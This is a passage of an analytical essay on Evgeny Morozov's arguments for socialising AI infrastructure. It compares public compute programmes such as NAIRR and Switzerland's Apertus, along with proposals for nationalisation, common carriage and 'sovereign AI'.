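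Morozov instead questions the premise, arguing that what counts as scarce, as a resource or as a competing use depends on history. Sometimes, he says, the most radical course is to create a situation in which the old dilemma no longer applies. This argument has some merit. A housing office that needs help with its own documents may manage with a small model, and the belief that useful AI requires an enormous one benefits the companies that own the largest data centres. If cities wanted different things from AI, they might need far fewer chips. But they would still need some, and two cities couldn't use the same chips at the same time.

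Morozov writes that Benanav wants blueprints and has received a "mood board", and he partly concedes the point: "Fair enough, as far as it goes." He says he did eventually solve many of the puzzles behind "Digital Socialism?", but he doesn't present the solutions, which mattered less than he had hoped. In his view, no mechanism, however well designed, can make people want socialism. He argues that defenders of the market long ago stopped relying on its efficiency and began to praise it as a place where people try things out and remake themselves. He cites a 1991 article by the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who described the market as a creative process with no outside goal by which to judge it. AI strengthens that appeal. A person who builds a prototype with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is doing serious work under real limits and also feels they are making something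 new. Morozov doubts that a promise of more committee meetings can compete with that experience.

This is a fair criticism of Benanav, who explains how his boards would work but says little about how anyone would win the power to create them. It also applies to Morozov, who doesn't identify a party or movement that would fight for municipal models and had none to promote the 2015 proposal. But a popular movement that won power would still have to answer Benanav's question when it wrote its first budget.

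Morozov's and Benanav's positions are closer than the tone suggests. Morozov is right to worry about making people justify projects too early, because a board that ranks projects by their likely benefits will tend to pass over an archive whose uses nobody can predict. Benanav's Free Sector already lets groups develop ideas without justifying them in advance. Neither man proposes it, but a public body could apply the same principle to compute by reserving a fixed share for projects with no required forecast of results, and allocating the rest by open competition. Voters or their representatives would still have to decide the size of that share.

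### Knowledge as an inheritance

In September 2026 Morozov returned to the subject of the people whose knowledge goes into AI systems. *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse* ("How AI can become a force for liberation"), published in the Swedish left-wing newspaper Flamman, opens with a parking fine. In July 2024 the company Parkingeye charged Loren Cole, a 37-year-old chef, £60 in the Lancashire town of Ormskirk. Cole used ChatGPT to contest the charge, won in court, billed the company for the time spent on the dispute and received £462, including interest and fees.

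Morozov thinks the left would be foolish to dismiss this, though he doesn't call it revolutionary. He writes that many on the left have decided AI is something to fight, pause and socialize, and are missing their greatest opportunity in a century. He now treats "socialize" as a reflex of others on the left, eleven years after his interview "Socialize the Data Centres!"

He then says that Cole's case almost certainly became training material, so the model can now reproduce Cole's method, while Cole's neighbours have to start again. The claim about training is a guess, and the neighbours aren't quite so helpless. They can ask the same chatbot, and a tenants' group could share copies of successful letters without any AI. But the example makes the old complaint about data more concrete. Companies now absorb people's skills as well as their clicks and movements, and sell the skills back to them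 through monthly subscriptions.

Morozov puts this in terms he takes from Marx. When people work, they deposit their abilities in tools, words and machines, and later get them back in some form. In early twentieth-century time-and-motion studies, managers used stopwatches to extract what factory workers knew and returned it as instruction cards. AI returns the abilities themselves, such as advice, strategy and judgement, but as somebody else's property. Morozov distinguishes a politics of distribution, which asks who gets what, from a politics of inheritance, which asks what people can become with the abilities that earlier generations left behind. He says the left has spent a century on distribution and has neglected inheritance.

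Owning the infrastructure matters to both distribution and inheritance. A subscriber who gets a cheaper chatbot from a public supplier benefits from better distribution. Inheritance would require that people can study, correct and reuse what the model has learned from them, which a change of owner doesn't guarantee. The essay's standfirst suggests that the left follow the Swedish trade union movement and take AI into its own hands, so collective control is still part of the proposal.

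On 5 October, Morozov gave a lecture at the London School of Economics titled *Socialism after AI*. The International Network for Democratic Economic Planning published the abstract in *Recording Of Socialism After AI Talk By Evgeny Morozov Uploaded* (2026). The abstract repeats his charge that socialists lack a theory of how people act through technology, and it gives states a larger role than he gave them in 2025, when he relied more on cities and cooperatives. It also links Europe's search for AI sovereignty, meaning control over its own AI systems and computing, to poorer countries' long experience of technological dependence. In the abstract, the question is "no longer only who owns the machines" but also who controls the infrastructures through which societies learn, create, remember and govern. In December, Morozov returned to state power in *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?* (2026), an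 essay on capitalism and the rivalry between the United States and China.

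## What does the 2015 argument offer to today's debate over public compute?

Morozov's 2015 programme depended on his claim that technology companies get their power mainly from data. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become counterexamples. They started without a search engine, a phone system or a social network, and they now build some of the strongest AI models in the world. They could scrape much of the text they needed from the web, but they also needed a great deal of computing capacity, most of which they rent. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

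Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It adds up different makes of chip by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The estimate is of ownership, not use, so capacity that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's.

Data still matters a great deal to the companies Morozov had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. They use some of it to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees, which requires records of what people click and watch. Both companies credit AI with recent growth in their advertising, which helps pay for their chips. Taking personal data off the market would hurt that business, but it would hurt Oracle much less, because Oracle mainly rents its chips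 to others.

AI assistants may also collect more intimate records than search engines did. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a 2023 post on the blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders compared a future assistant to a butler who hears every conversation and never forgets. This is a good reason to keep Morozov's worry about data, which also gives a company an edge in advertising and in any service that has to know its user. But his account of corporate power needs changing, because compute largely determines who can build a general model and how many people can use it at once.

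The change also weakens his argument for a single provider, because data centres don't improve with use the way search engines do. Five companies own most of the capacity because it is so expensive to build, and several public owners could exist beside them with enough funding. Public compute is therefore easier to defend than the 2015 scheme. A town can also own a data centre without creating the central pool of personal data, such as records of every resident's bus journeys, that made Morozov's plan risky.

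Morozov also said in *Socialize the Data Centres!* that Google and Facebook had to be present at every level, from operating systems to indexing, to control the whole "stack". That remark has aged better. He didn't mention chips, but they fit easily as another level.

### What two public programmes own

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. GovExec (2026) reports that it gives researchers access to computing, data and models, and that its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot's authorisation ran until January 2026, and the agency is now making the programme permanent, but its legal footing is less secure than that suggests. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law.

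NAIRR coordinates machines that mostly belong to other organisations. Its pilot combined federal supercomputers with cloud credits from industry (Granted, *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a central operations office (Bruch, 2026). The award, which averages $7 million a year, doesn't cover buying infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). A separate $100 million programme will support regional hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, 2026). In 2023 a task force created by Congress recommended spending $2.6 billion on computing and data for researchers.

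Researchers have done useful work with the computing available. The pilot supported more than 700 projects in two years, on subjects from protein prediction to tracking epidemics, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). Nvidia gives participating researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so the minimum is 32, which is plenty for many experiments but far too few to train a large general model.

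Switzerland has gone further. ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus, a language model whose training data and code anyone can inspect. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano that belongs to the public centre and runs on roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips. Only researchers get time on the machine, but anyone can run the model on their own hardware, under a licence that allows commercial use. People without suitable hardware can use it through a website, Public AI, whose partners for models and compute include both the Swiss centre and Amazon Web Services.

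Neither programme comes close to the largest private sites. The Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had computing capacity equal to about 300,000 H100s in June 2025, around thirty times that of Alps if each of the Swiss machine's chips counts as roughly one H100. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it estimates that New Carlisle could power about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment by November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946. The whole city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and some will be wrong by a wide margin.

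NAIRR socializes little by Morozov's 2015 standard. Companies lend it computing capacity and can withdraw it, and it benefits researchers rather than citizens at large. Apertus comes closer because public institutions own both the model and Alps, the machine it was trained on. But the Swiss built something new alongside the private companies and took nothing out of the market, and residents have no vote on what is trained on Alps next.

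Apertus does better by the standard Morozov adopted in 2025, when he asked what a tool lets people do. The canton of Ticino uses the model in an in-house service that translates confidential government documents, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). In 2015 Morozov mocked the idea that Europe could match Google by "dumping a dozen billion dollars on a university". That criticism doesn't apply to Apertus, which project leader Imanol Schlag says "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

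### Should the public own the models or the machines?

Schneier and Sanders have argued for publicly built AI since 2023, but they have changed their minds about data centres. They first proposed that the US government develop models itself and leave chip-making and cloud computing to private firms, which made the plan affordable. They rejected the cheaper option of licensing private models because the government would learn little about how companies had trained them and would still need complicated rules to control them.

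Schneier and Sanders put part of this case to Morozov directly in 2024, in *Trust Issues in AI*, their reply to his Boston Review essay. They agreed with much of his criticism of corporate control but defended the use of AI to reach fixed goals, pointing out that Morozov himself uses it to learn languages. They thought the bigger problem was that a few companies decide in secret what values a model reflects and which questions it may answer. The alternatives they listed included BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration trained on public computing infrastructure in 2022, and SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages.

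By August 2026, Schneier and Sanders also wanted public ownership of the computing hardware. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes splitting each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory. Local or regional bodies would own the computing operations and run them like water or electricity utilities, with strict rules on prices. This revives the 1960s idea of a computer utility that Morozov described in New Left Review, and it fits his title better than anything he proposed in the interview.

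Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would give a government few data centres, because the companies rent nearly all of their compute. The government would acquire researchers, models and large bills from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and would have to buy or rent the data centres separately. The plan also depends on investors giving up on the companies, but both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Schneier and Sanders concede that they don't know when either company might fail.

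Morozov's later work suggests another objection, that a nationalised laboratory could keep making the same chatbot. Schneier and Sanders partly answer it by proposing public laboratories that would train only on properly licensed data, take no money from advertisers and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. The product would then change along with its ownership, but Congress would choose the changes, and Morozov would probably say that users still had little part in the design.

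Ellen Goodman, a law professor, would leave the data centres privately owned and regulate access to them. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in a manifesto to distribute superintelligence to everyone, but conceded that compute will always be finite, so using it for one purpose means forgoing another. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) replies that Meta and its rivals would decide who gets the compute. She would subject them to duties that US law has long applied to railways and telephone companies, including common carriage, which obliges a supplier to serve all customers on fair terms.

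She overstates the contrast between Meta and the four other giants. She attributes the 70% share of compute to those four and describes Meta as trying to catch up, but Epoch AI's figure includes Meta. The correction helps her argument because it puts Zuckerberg among the owners she wants to regulate.

Common carriage is also stronger regulation than the higher tax bill Morozov dismissed in 2015. It would stop Amazon from refusing a customer who competed with Anthropic, for example. But an archive of endangered languages could have the same right as OpenAI to rent 10,000 chips and still be unable to afford them. If the data centre were full, somebody would also have to decide who waits, which is Benanav's question again. A public owner could reserve time for the archive. A regulator could require a private owner to do the same, but that goes beyond non-discrimination, and the owner would want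 compensation.

### Sovereignty as a product

Governments outside the United States usually discuss public compute as "sovereign AI". Nvidia did much to popularise the phrase. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, and Stanford HAI describes the company as a main driver and beneficiary of the idea. Epoch AI reports that sovereign projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and that companies appear to own most of these projects. Deloitte predicted that countries would commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI computing in 2026.

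Morozov (2025) said that "Sovereignty for Sale", an essay for Le Monde diplomatique that November, was about the emptiness of this rhetoric. He gave examples in February 2026 in *Pax Silica* (ALAI, 2026), a Latin American magazine issue that takes its name from a US-led alliance on chips and minerals. One example is Argentina, where OpenAI and the firm Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre that could cost $25 billion and use up to 500 megawatts. Argentina would provide the land, energy and permits, while control of the models and cloud services would stay abroad. Morozov says sovereignty then comes to mean the right to host other people's machines.

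He also writes that a very large data centre resembles a privately run public utility more than a factory. Once a government runs its administration through one, the owner has a great deal of bargaining power over it. In 2015 he noticed that cloud companies avoided the word "utility", and eleven years later he uses it to explain why a country might regret leaving such a data centre privately owned.

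Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare sovereign AI with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East. American and European companies obtained exclusive rights to land, which gave them enough control to undermine the host governments' authority. AI companies now get to define what sovereignty means by selling "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because oil companies came to extract a resource while AI companies come to sell a product. But AI companies may also take data away, so Yew and colleagues recommend tracing where data goes and measuring how much technology a country acquires from such a deal.

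Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights to own, control, access and possess data about their communities, against the federal government as well as companies. This form of sovereignty does not depend on a vendor and is close to the collective ownership Morozov wanted. He left open who would belong to the collective and how it would make decisions, but each nation already has members and ways of deciding. This approach would be harder to copy in a city where people move in and out every week.

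The investor Nathan Benaich draws the opposite lesson from the same dependence. In Fortune (2025) he wrote that no country can isolate itself from global flows of chips, software and talent, and that governments chasing independence end up more dependent on foreign suppliers. That fairly describes a government that buys a "sovereign" package from an American cloud company, but it is less convincing about Apertus. Switzerland relies on Nvidia for chips, but Alps would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling to the Swiss, and the universities could retrain the model without anyone's permission. A rented cloud service can end when the contract does. Owning the hardware gives a country several years to find another supplier, though it doesn't make the country independent.

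### Building less, or waiting for prices to fall

Some campaigners want to stop new data centres from being built rather than change who owns them. In December 2025 Food & Water Watch and more than 200 other groups asked the US Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, citing the electricity and water the centres use. Morozov's essay for ALAI supports part of this complaint. He reports that in January 2026 the White House urged PJM, the largest US grid operator, to hold an emergency power auction because demand from data centres was straining supply. He expects the important conflicts to be over energy prices, water, land, working conditions and the legal status of data.

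Public ownership doesn't answer this objection by itself. New Carlisle would use as much electricity under a regional utility as it does under Amazon. A public owner could decide to build less, and Schneier and Sanders argue that cooperation would save energy by ending the rivalry in which each company trains its own enormous model. But a public owner could also face pressure to build more if voters wanted cheap AI or the town wanted the revenue. A moratorium, however, would freeze the present distribution. The five companies would keep their 71%, their existing sites would become more valuable, and a city that wanted a small data centre of its own couldn't build one. An exemption for small public projects would address only the last of these problems.

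Defenders of the market can reply that falling prices are widening access without any of this. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling very fast. If it fell tenfold in a year, an organisation that paid $30,000 for a model to answer 100,000 hard questions would pay $3,000 the next year. Models that anyone can download are also only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

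This is the best argument against a large public building programme. Chips lose value quickly, and a government that takes five years to approve a data centre may open it with obsolete equipment. Low prices also make it much less urgent to give schools and clinics access to ordinary AI tools, since they can buy it or run a free model.

Cheaper AI has not dispersed ownership of the hardware, though. The five companies' share of compute rose while prices were collapsing. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The price of last year's performance can fall while access to the newest models stays scarce, and the owners of the chips decide who gets access first. Researchers who want to train a model differently, rather than use a company's existing one, need many chips at once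 for weeks or months.

Falling prices therefore favour a modest kind of public ownership. A canton that wants to translate confidential documents needs a good open model, enough chips to run it and staff who can repair it, not a data centre on the scale of New Carlisle. Everything but the staff is getting cheaper. Training the open model is still expensive, and a canton that leaves it to companies depends on them to keep giving models away. Switzerland's public supercomputer gives Ticino an alternative to relying on those companies.
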